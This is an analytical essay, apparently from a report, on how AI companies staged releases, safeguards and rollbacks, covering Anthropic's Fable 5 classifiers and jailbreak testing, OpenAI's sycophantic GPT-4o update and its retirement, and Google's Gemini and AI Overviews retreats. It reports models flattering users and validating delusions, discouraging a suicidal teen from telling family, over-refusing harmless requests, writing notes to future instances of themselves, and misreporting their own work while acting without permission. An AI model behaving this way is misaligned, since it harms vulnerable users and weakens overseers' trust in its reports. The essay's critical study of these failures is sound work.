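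Anthropic planned to try such safeguards on a weaker model first. A week or so later, it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with automatic blocks on high-risk cybersecurity requests. It had also experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's hacking ability. On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations access to Mythos Preview, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic said in the same announcement that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

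Seven days later, Anthropic released a model of this class to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards, while the public version, Fable 5, had classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers). When the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

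Anthropic's evidence for widening came mainly from people trying to break the safeguards:

- Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user act as if the safeguards were absent.
- Other outside testers had not found one for long tasks either, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test.
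- One partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful cybersecurity requests, even when it applied 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

This is good evidence that the safeguards were hard to break, but weaker evidence of how long they would last. If every hour of testing had the same chance of success, the rate could, by the rule of three, be as high as one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. At that rate, attackers would find about 30 in 10,000 hours. In practice, skill matters more than hours, so the institute's quick progress is more worrying than the bug bounty is reassuring. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make them take enough time and resources that they could be caught before anyone used them widely.

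No earlier stage had given unvetted users a Mythos-class model. The Glasswing partners had one, but they were vetted defenders with little reason to misuse it. Opus 4.7 was available to the public with its safeguards, but attackers had less to gain from breaking them. Anthropic then went from about 200 organizations to the general public in one step. It could have added a stage by giving Fable 5 to a small random share of its customers for a few weeks, but that would have delayed the benefits for everyone else, and the sample might not have included a determined attacker.

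An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that some harmless requests might be blocked at first, but that the company wanted to make the model generally available, safely, as soon as it could. The company did stage access for subscribers, who were to get Fable 5 at no extra cost for two weeks and then pay for usage until there was enough computing capacity. That schedule managed demand and was not designed to reveal harm.

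Anthropic also said that its measures against using Fable 5 to develop competing models would reduce the model's effectiveness without telling the user (quoted in Willison, 2026, a software developer's blog). The company expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Users who don't know about such a measure cannot report that it was applied by mistake, so hiding it weakens the feedback that a staged release depends on. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company agreed within days to disclose when it rejected or downgraded requests.

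On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A company can restrict a release by region or nationality only if it can tell which users qualify. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

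Anthropic then loosened other safeguards. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. The company had blocked almost all biology at launch because waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes another change, which let the next version find software flaws but not write code to exploit them. Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. In October, the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three levels of access for security professionals whose work requires more access.

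Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with advice from experts and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. The announcement reports how much more convenient the model became, but not how many dangerous requests the classifier missed before and after the change. Readers therefore have to trust the company that the model remained about as safe.

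## Deciding when usage data and testers disagree: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best documented case of a company choosing between favorable usage data and the doubts of its own testers. OpenAI published its post-mortem on 2 May, a week after the launch, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries published their investigation in the New York Times that November. The two accounts agree on most of what happened but differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem.

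### How OpenAI chose the version called HH

Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for this update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They wanted gains in science, coding and harder-to-define traits such as intuition, and had also been improving ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. They picked a handful of versions with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then ran an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

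HH also had to undergo a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team said HH felt off because it tried too hard to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated terms. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel about the sycophancy.

OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day, when Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

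In OpenAI's account, the testers' objection was vague. Its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The employees who spoke to the Times remembered a specific complaint. Their account implies that the company knew what the fault was and launched anyway, while OpenAI's implies that its testing had failed to identify the fault. Neither account is clearly more reliable, because OpenAI was writing under heavy criticism and the employees were speaking months later, when everyone knew what had gone wrong. Both could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy on Slack but never made it a formal finding.

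OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, already discouraged it.

### How user approval entered training

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences since before the model's first release. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes an internal shift from professionals' evaluations of answers toward user feedback, including one-click ratings. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked a user which of two answers was better. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal. People involved told Schechner and colleagues that the practice was called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

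Engineers train a model to have the same preferences as users in these comparisons, then use that model to train the chatbot to "max out the score", as one of them described it. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way did not do noticeably better on OpenAI's tests of science or reasoning. But a version that OpenAI entered anonymously did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Training on user signals also raised daily active users by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

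The April update added another reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and the update's other changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks about a weak business idea, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.3 points higher, while a signal based on user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. If the feedback signal has a quarter of the total weight, the candid answer wins by 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 to 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. If engineers then add a second signal with the same bias and another quarter of the weight, the primary signal's share falls to half. The flattering answer now wins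 by 0.2 to 0.15, and training pushes the model toward flattery. Engineers who tested either added signal alone would have seen no problem. OpenAI similarly said in its early assessment that changes to feedback, memory and data freshness had each looked beneficial, but together may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI could test the explanation by retraining HH without the thumbs reward and seeing whether the flattery disappeared, but it has not published such a test.

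The thumbs reward probably was not the only cause. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version that HH replaced. If the reward was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery in March. LUPO could have, because OpenAI was already using it. But the reward may not have been new. In its first statement, on 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models' behavior. Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed not to have used the ratings as a reward before, since it had been collecting them for years.

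### Why the review did not stop HH

OpenAI's offline evaluations of behavior generally looked good, but none of those in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and mirroring (copying the user's tone or views), but the launch process did not yet include their work. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so no technical obstacle prevented OpenAI from building one.

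Such a test could also have been small. Detecting rare harms takes hundreds of thousands of users, but flattery shows up in ordinary answers. Suppose 10 percent of the old version's answers flattered the user, and 15 percent of the new version's did. By the earlier formula for sizing a rollout stage, a company would need to grade only about 680 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could have taken these answers from the A/B test it was already running.

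The A/B test measured whether people liked HH, which OpenAI had partly trained to be liked. A good result therefore showed that the training had worked, but was weaker evidence that the model was better. OpenAI had also picked HH from a handful of candidates because users preferred it and were more likely to return to it daily. If usefulness and flattery varied independently among the candidates and had equal effects on approval, on average half of the winner's lead would come from flattery. User approval had thus affected the training, the choice of candidate and the launch decision, so none of these was an independent check on the others.

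Only the testers noticed anything wrong during the review, and OpenAI had no rule for handling objections that weren't backed by a measurement. According to the Times, they also gave their opinion after HH had done well in the A/B test, so they were arguing against a version that already looked successful. OpenAI asked whether subjective flags alone justified withholding the update, which in effect required the testers to prove that HH was bad.

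OpenAI's decision had some merit. Testers' judgments are partly a matter of taste, and a company that stopped whenever one of them felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI has not published how often the doubts raised in earlier vibe checks proved groundless. If nine in ten did, ignoring this one was less careless than it looks in hindsight.

Instead of launching HH to everyone or abandoning it, OpenAI could have kept it in the A/B test for another week while staff compared its answers with the old version's. If a bad launch does ten times as much harm as a week's delay, and a week is enough to find out whether the testers are right, then waiting makes sense whenever they have more than a one-in-ten chance of being right. A bad launch probably was that harmful, because OpenAI served 500 million people a week at the time. The testers' chance of being right was probably also high enough,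 because Model Behavior was the team OpenAI had hired to judge tone.

### What the complaints caught and what they missed

As soon as HH was out, users began complaining that ChatGPT had become absurdly sycophantic and was showering them with unearned praise. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as expected, and began a rollback on Monday.

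It is unclear why people complained about a version that the A/B testers had liked. One possible reason is that flattery is pleasant at first but becomes irritating with repetition. OpenAI's own explanation was similar. It admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Another possible reason is that the people complaining were not typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them OpenAI's "most vocal users", and most people may have continued to mildly enjoy the compliments. OpenAI has not published whether ratings or daily return rates fell that weekend. If they did not, the company reversed the launch because it trusted people's descriptions of the model over its average scores, which it had declined to do a few days earlier.

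These complaints came quickly because the flaw was easy to see and show. Anyone could ask a silly question, get a ridiculous compliment and post a screenshot within a minute. The people at greatest risk were unlikely to complain about sycophancy because they believed what the chatbot told them. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had found a formula that would break the internet. It also advised the recruiter to contact national security agencies. The people who wrote to Altman in March mostly described wonderful experiences.

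The worst harms also took longer than a weekend to become known. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. He started these conversations weeks before HH came out, so his death cannot simply be attributed to that version. But the delay would have been just as long if HH had been responsible, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

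The strange emails to Altman, which arrived about a month before the launch, were an early warning that might have helped OpenAI. Neither account of the decision mentions anyone connecting them with the testers' complaint that HH was too eager to validate people. Each was weak evidence alone, but together they pointed to a specific danger that the A/B test could not measure.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

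In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to:

- approve each model's behavior explicitly before launch, and block launches over bad behavior on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good";
- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, including tests of whether models follow the Model Spec;
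- add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, so that interested users could give feedback before launch;
- announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published about three months later, reports OpenAI's first sycophancy results. On a fixed set of messages that could elicit sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic answers was 69 percent lower with GPT-5 for free users and 75 percent lower for paying users. These tests checked users' real conversations for sycophancy instead of asking whether people liked the answers, a kind of measurement OpenAI lacked in April.

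The results are less reassuring because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way may learn to avoid the flattery that the grader detects but keep subtler kinds that the grader misses. OpenAI did not report a starting rate for the A/B figures, so they do not show how common sycophantic answers still were.

OpenAI has also made its other tests more realistic. For GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, it estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content on a sample resembling real traffic, as well as testing it on deliberately difficult prompts. It also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October 2025 update.

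With its next update, OpenAI could act on the tests for emotional reliance and mental health it had added that month. It released GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025, having designed it to be more conversational. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares the model with the 3 October version.

| | Difficult fixed conversations | Early A/B measurements |
|---|---|---|
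| Mental health | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Self-harm and suicide | Not among the regressions listed | No clear change, low confidence |

OpenAI launched the model anyway, said it would keep investigating, and noted that the model still did better than the August version on mental health and emotional reliance. The A/B measurements had wide error bars because bad answers were very rare and the tests were small. Under a non-inferiority rule, that uncertainty would have been a reason to hold the update and test it with more people. OpenAI seems to have applied something closer to the weaker kind of guardrail, which requires proof of harm.

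That may have been a reasonable decision. The fixed conversations are close to a worst case, since they are typically very long and begin with bad answers from earlier models. The other new model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, did slightly worse on them for emotional reliance but better in the A/B test, with high confidence, so the decline on the fixed conversations may have been a false alarm. Still, emotional reliance was one of the problems behind the April failure, and both kinds of evidence indicated that GPT-5.1 Instant had become worse on it. The promise to block launches evidently did not cover every decline on such a measure. The addendum also has no section on sycophancy, although such a section would be most useful for a friendlier model.

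A month later, according to Schechner and colleagues, executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 so the company could improve it. Schechner and colleagues do not report that these employees were worried about safety, so the episode does not show that OpenAI broke its promise. Platformer noted that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 gave better answers about suicide, self-harm and mental health and mistakenly refused fewer requests.

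OpenAI has partly kept its promise to communicate. The GPT-5.1 addendum discloses regressions in an incremental update, which OpenAI had not done in April 2025. But Willison complained that the addendum gives almost no detail about what its benchmarks test beyond names such as "emotional reliance". In September 2026 OpenAI went further and set up a framework for reporting its models' misbehavior soon after observing it, even before explaining or fixing the cause. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six reports. In one of them, an unreleased model had written instructions to future instances of itself in 27 cases during training. Outsiders have much less evidence about whether OpenAI has kept its promise to value hands-on testing, because they cannot see how much a tester's opinion counts in a meeting.

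By 2026 OpenAI was stopping models over their behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before employees can use it widely as a coding agent, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI introduced these measures after a security incident and because of the model's hacking ability, so the risks of autonomous agents were a bigger reason for them than HH was.

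The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it was also less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

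Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was still an easier decision than holding HH would have been. OpenAI could name two specific faults and say that the model had regressed, which suggests that it had measurements to compare. There is also no public sign that users loved the model in an A/B test. With HH, the company had to weigh strong results from users against a few people's sense that something was off. If OpenAI has since held back a model in that situation, it has not said so publicly.

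## Rolling back, and choosing what to return to

Once a company decides that a released version is doing harm, it has to choose how much to roll back and what to give users instead. Giving the model new instructions takes effect within hours but leaves the faulty model in place. The company can also withdraw the model entirely, but by then some people may rely on it.

### From new instructions to full withdrawal

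The table lists the options from lightest to heaviest. The speeds assume that the company runs the model on its own servers and has prepared for the step.

| Option | Speed | Side effects | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model's instructions | Hours | Can alter unrelated answers | Habits the model learned in training |
| Narrow a feature | Hours to days | Blocks harmless uses too | Harmful requests worded in ways the block misses |
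| Allow fewer users | Hours to days | Cuts off people who used the model safely | Risk to and from everyone who keeps access |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day for ChatGPT in 2025 | Loses the update's improvements | Any fault the earlier version shares |
| Withdraw the model completely | Hours | Breaks products built on it and distresses people attached to it | Copies outside the company's control |

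None of these options undoes earlier harm. A man who believes he has found a formula that will break the internet may keep believing it after the chatbot stops agreeing with him.

Restricting a model to trusted users works only if the company can keep everyone else out. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers get around a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers, realizes that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, and withdraws it from everyone.

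Full withdrawal is easiest in the first days. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta pulled Galactica, which made up false information, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few other products depended on either model when it was withdrawn. They recommend that companies arrange fallback systems for customers in advance and use contracts that let them restrict a model.

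A company cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Meta can publish a better version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model in the therapist experiment described earlier, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one.

### April 2025: returning to a version with the same fault

HH, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had launched because A/B testers liked it, reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday, as a stopgap, the company took the lightest option and changed ChatGPT's system prompt. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. According to OpenAI, the rollback took about 24 hours because staff had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

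Willison (2025) published the system prompt from before and after the change, which replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem and that the new wording was a temporary workaround. OpenAI says the change quickly reduced much of the harm, though it has published no measurements. Even a modest improvement was worthwhile, since the alternative was to leave HH unchanged for another day or two.

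OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Its first public statement said GG had "more balanced behavior", which was presumably true compared with HH. But GG was one of the updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman said in his post about the sycophancy that the updates also had "some very good parts" (quoted in Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*).

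GG was a reasonable choice for the first few days. It had just served hundreds of millions of people for a month, so OpenAI knew it ran reliably, and it flattered users less than HH did. But it was a poor long-term choice. GPT-4o remained the default for another three months, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout that spring and summer.

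Going back one more version might not have been enough either. The strange emails to Altman began in March and GG came out late that month, so some of the senders had probably been talking to its predecessor. The previous version is the easiest to restore, but a company should call it safe only after testing it for the fault that prompted the rollback. By the earlier estimate, this test would have required grading about 680 answers from each version, and OpenAI could have tested several older versions in the same week. If the least sycophantic version had been much worse at mathematics, OpenAI could have kept GG for most questions and sent emotional conversations to another model. It began doing something similar in September.

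A company also has to test the old version inside the current product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had an AI model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They tested GPT-4o both in ChatGPT and through the API, the connection that software developers use. OpenAI's documentation implied that the underlying model was the same, yet human graders recorded nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API. When the researchers retested one API model under the same name two months later, its behavior had completely reversed. The study was small and its graders agreed only moderately, but it suggests that restoring an old model under new instructions and filters may not restore its old behavior.

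### Google's two retreats in 2024

Google narrowed features in 2024 instead of withdrawing whole products. In February its Gemini chatbot produced racially diverse images of people where this made no historical sense. After what AP called a social media outcry, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people but left the rest of the chatbot running. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range was wrong, and the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

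Few people could have come to depend on the feature, because it was only three weeks old. Raghavan promised extensive testing before it returned, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", according to Michigan Public (2024).

Google brought back images of people about six months later with a new image model, Imagen 3. It offered them first to paying users, in English, and planned to add more users and languages gradually. It still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of children. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red teaming as evidence that the feature was ready, but gives no results. That was a weak public case for expanding access, though the risk was limited because anyone could see a historically absurd image and report it.

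Google's retreat on AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, was harder to see from outside. After the summaries were ridiculed in May 2024, Google stopped showing them for some kinds of query where they had not been helpful and added restrictions on health topics. It also relied less on posts by ordinary users where these could mislead, as when one summary repeated advice from a forum to stick cheese to pizza with glue.

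BrightEdge, a company that tracks search results for marketers, measured the effects. Summaries fell from 11 to 7 percent of queries during June, according to its figures in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low*. The share fell from 26 to 13 percent for education queries and from 14 percent to almost zero for entertainment queries. Citations of Reddit fell by 86 percent and citations of Quora by more than 99 percent.

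Not all of this was a response to the incident. TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?* points out that the share was about 15 percent in April and was already falling before the official launch. The collapse in forum citations is better evidence of a response, because it matches a change Google said it had made. Other figures are harder to reconcile with Google's account. For example, searches containing "symptoms of" became 12 percent more likely to produce a summary during the period when Google said it was strengthening its health protections.

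Google then expanded the feature to other countries in August and to more than 100 countries in October, when it expected to reach over a billion people a month. Venkatachary (2024), in *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world*, justifies the expansion by saying feedback was highly positive and people preferred searching with the summaries. The announcement includes no figures on errors or harm and does not update the violation rate Google had published in May.

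User preference is much weaker evidence for AI health summaries than for images, because a person who asks about a blood test usually cannot tell when the answer is misleading. In January 2026, after a Guardian investigation, Google removed the summaries for two questions about the normal range of liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded versions of the questions could still produce a summary. Google had said in 2024 that it avoided such query-by-query fixes, which can miss other wordings of the same question.

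### When users want the riskier version back

OpenAI faced the opposite problem after it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. In October, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5's recommendations were "truly beautifully done", but that it missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests within ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic and seldom challenged the user.

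Many users hated the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote that the earlier model had felt "like a friend of my heart" and that they had cried all morning over losing it. Others complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly or was less creative. OpenAI had given users no time to adjust, and during the launch demonstration it had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

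OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says this happened within 24 hours, while other accounts say it took days. Paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o again, but GPT-5 remained the default. This was much safer than returning everyone to the old model, since new users would not use GPT-4o unless they paid and selected it. But it also gave the model back to the people most attached to it, some of whom it may have been harming.

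In September OpenAI restricted GPT-4o further by letting ChatGPT switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how such changes added to users' grievances while GPT-4o was still available. The switching reduced the risk in the conversations where GPT-4o was most dangerous, but many of its admirers valued those conversations most.

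OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered more personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1 percent figure makes the group look smaller than it was. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could choose a model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of paying subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates the group at 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's daily users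 in the hundreds of millions, which would make the group several times larger.

Small percentages of users should also count equally on both sides of the decision. OpenAI had treated possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of weekly users as a reason to change its models. It could reasonably argue that psychosis is worse than losing a favorite chatbot, but not that the 0.1 percent of users facing that loss were too few to matter.

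### Weighing the distress of withdrawal

The protesters gave several reasons for wanting GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the model's first removal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to it as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6 percent did both. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7 versus 14.9 percent), but not clearly more likely to use the language of grief. The link to rights is partly a matter of definition, since complaints about choice and claims of rights overlap. If the finding about grief holds, keeping an old model as an option for a while should calm the anger, but the grief may return when the company removes it.

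These posts came from only 381 accounts and were written for an audience, so they show what upset people but not how many were upset or how badly. Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months and found that users also judged whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. A novelist whose prompts stop working loses the work that went into them, even if the new model scores higher on every test.

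*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on AI companions supports reading the protests as grief over an attachment rather than a rational judgment that the new model was less capable. It cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. If so, a company should treat the protests much like a high rate of returning users, since a harmful model could produce both. But a company that dismissed every protest as attachment could miss that the new model was worse. It can distinguish attachment from a real decline in quality by checking specific complaints, for example by giving both models the writing tasks that users say have suffered.

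The clinicians who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez took the distress seriously. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist who runs a hospital in Connecticut, was not surprised by the attachment, since people also form strong feelings for cars and houses. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, thought a friendly chatbot could help some isolated or neurodivergent people practice social skills. She expected healthy users to cope with losing it, but said others might grieve as they would for a friend, because "they're losing their support system". Her view is compatible with Vasan's, because GPT-5 can be the safer model for someone in crisis even if losing GPT-4o hurts that person.

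A company should estimate how much distress withdrawing a model would cause, but that distress is seldom a reason to keep a harmful model indefinitely. Suppose 100,000 people use an old version that seriously harms 20 more people a month than its replacement would, and removing it overnight would push one in 1,000 users, or 100 people, into a crisis. Giving two months' notice would mean 40 more people were seriously harmed. If the notice and some extra support reduced the crises from 100 to 40, the total would be 80, so waiting would be better. If they reduced the crises only to 70, the total would be 110, and the company should have removed the model at once. A six-month delay would harm 120 people, more than the overnight removal, even if nobody suffered a crisis when the model was withdrawn.

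OpenAI kept GPT-4o for about six months after restoring it and has not published an estimate of either number. The September switching may have greatly reduced the monthly harm, which would justify a longer wait. The company could also have closed GPT-4o to new users, so that no one else became attached to it while existing users were leaving.

Lai recommends planning for a model's end with archives, optional access to old versions, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. OpenAI's warmth controls were a step in that direction, but people who moved to GPT-5.1 for them soon had to move again. OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Carrying over an old personality is also risky, because the warmth people miss may be hard to separate from the sycophancy that made the old model dangerous.

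Some users tried to rebuild GPT-4o through the API, where versions of it remained available. The result may have been riskier, because in tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. Wu reports that the API version Kirgis and colleagues tested disappeared on 17 February. The latest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so these users could no longer get exactly the model they missed.

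A company can learn how much distress withdrawing a model causes by doing it in stages, like a release. It could first remove the old version from 10,000 randomly chosen users, offer them support, and compare how many show signs of crisis with the number among 10,000 users who still have it. Groups of that size would give it a better than 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent in the share of users showing such signs. If the rise were large, the company could give everyone else more notice and help. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary use in ChatGPT on a single day, so it had no such comparison.

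## Loosening a safeguard after an incident

After an incident, a company often adds a safeguard that makes its product less useful or less pleasant, and users soon ask the company to remove it. The usage data tend to support them. A limit on conversation length cuts the time people spend, and a more careful model annoys people who were never at risk. The safeguard's benefit is harder to see because it consists of incidents that no longer happen. A low incident rate may mean that the danger has passed, or only that the safeguard is working.

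Suppose a chatbot caused 100 serious incidents a month before its developer limited conversation length, and causes 5 a month now. Engineers have since added a filter, and a manager argues that the limit is no longer needed. If the filter alone would stop 80 percent of the original incidents, removing the limit would raise the number of incidents from 5 a month to 20. The company can't learn this from its current figures, because they only show how well the limit and the filter work together.

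### What a company should show first

A justified loosening should meet four conditions:

1. The company has measured the original harm, with a method it can repeat after the change.
2. It has shown that the replacement safeguard, which may simply be a better model, works without the old one.
3. It makes the change in stages.
4. It has written down what result would make it restore the old safeguard, and who decides.

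In the example, the company could lift the limit for a randomly chosen half of its users and restore it if that half has six or more incidents in a month. If the filter is as good as the limit, that half should have about 2.5 incidents, and the company would restore the limit by mistake about 4 percent of the time. If the filter stops only 80 percent, that half should have about 10, and the company would detect the problem about 93 percent of the time, but only after seven or eight extra incidents. If the incidents are deaths, the company should first try the filter on simulated conversations and lift the limit for far fewer people.

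A company can avoid some of this pressure by choosing safeguards that most users don't notice, such as the safety summaries OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2026.

### Bing's conversation limits in 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023 and offered it first to a limited group of users. In long conversations, it made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount. Microsoft's post on the first week of testing, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that 71 percent of ratings on the AI-written answers were thumbs-up. It also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or answer in a tone its designers had not intended. Microsoft thought that long sessions made it unclear to the model which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's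 tone.

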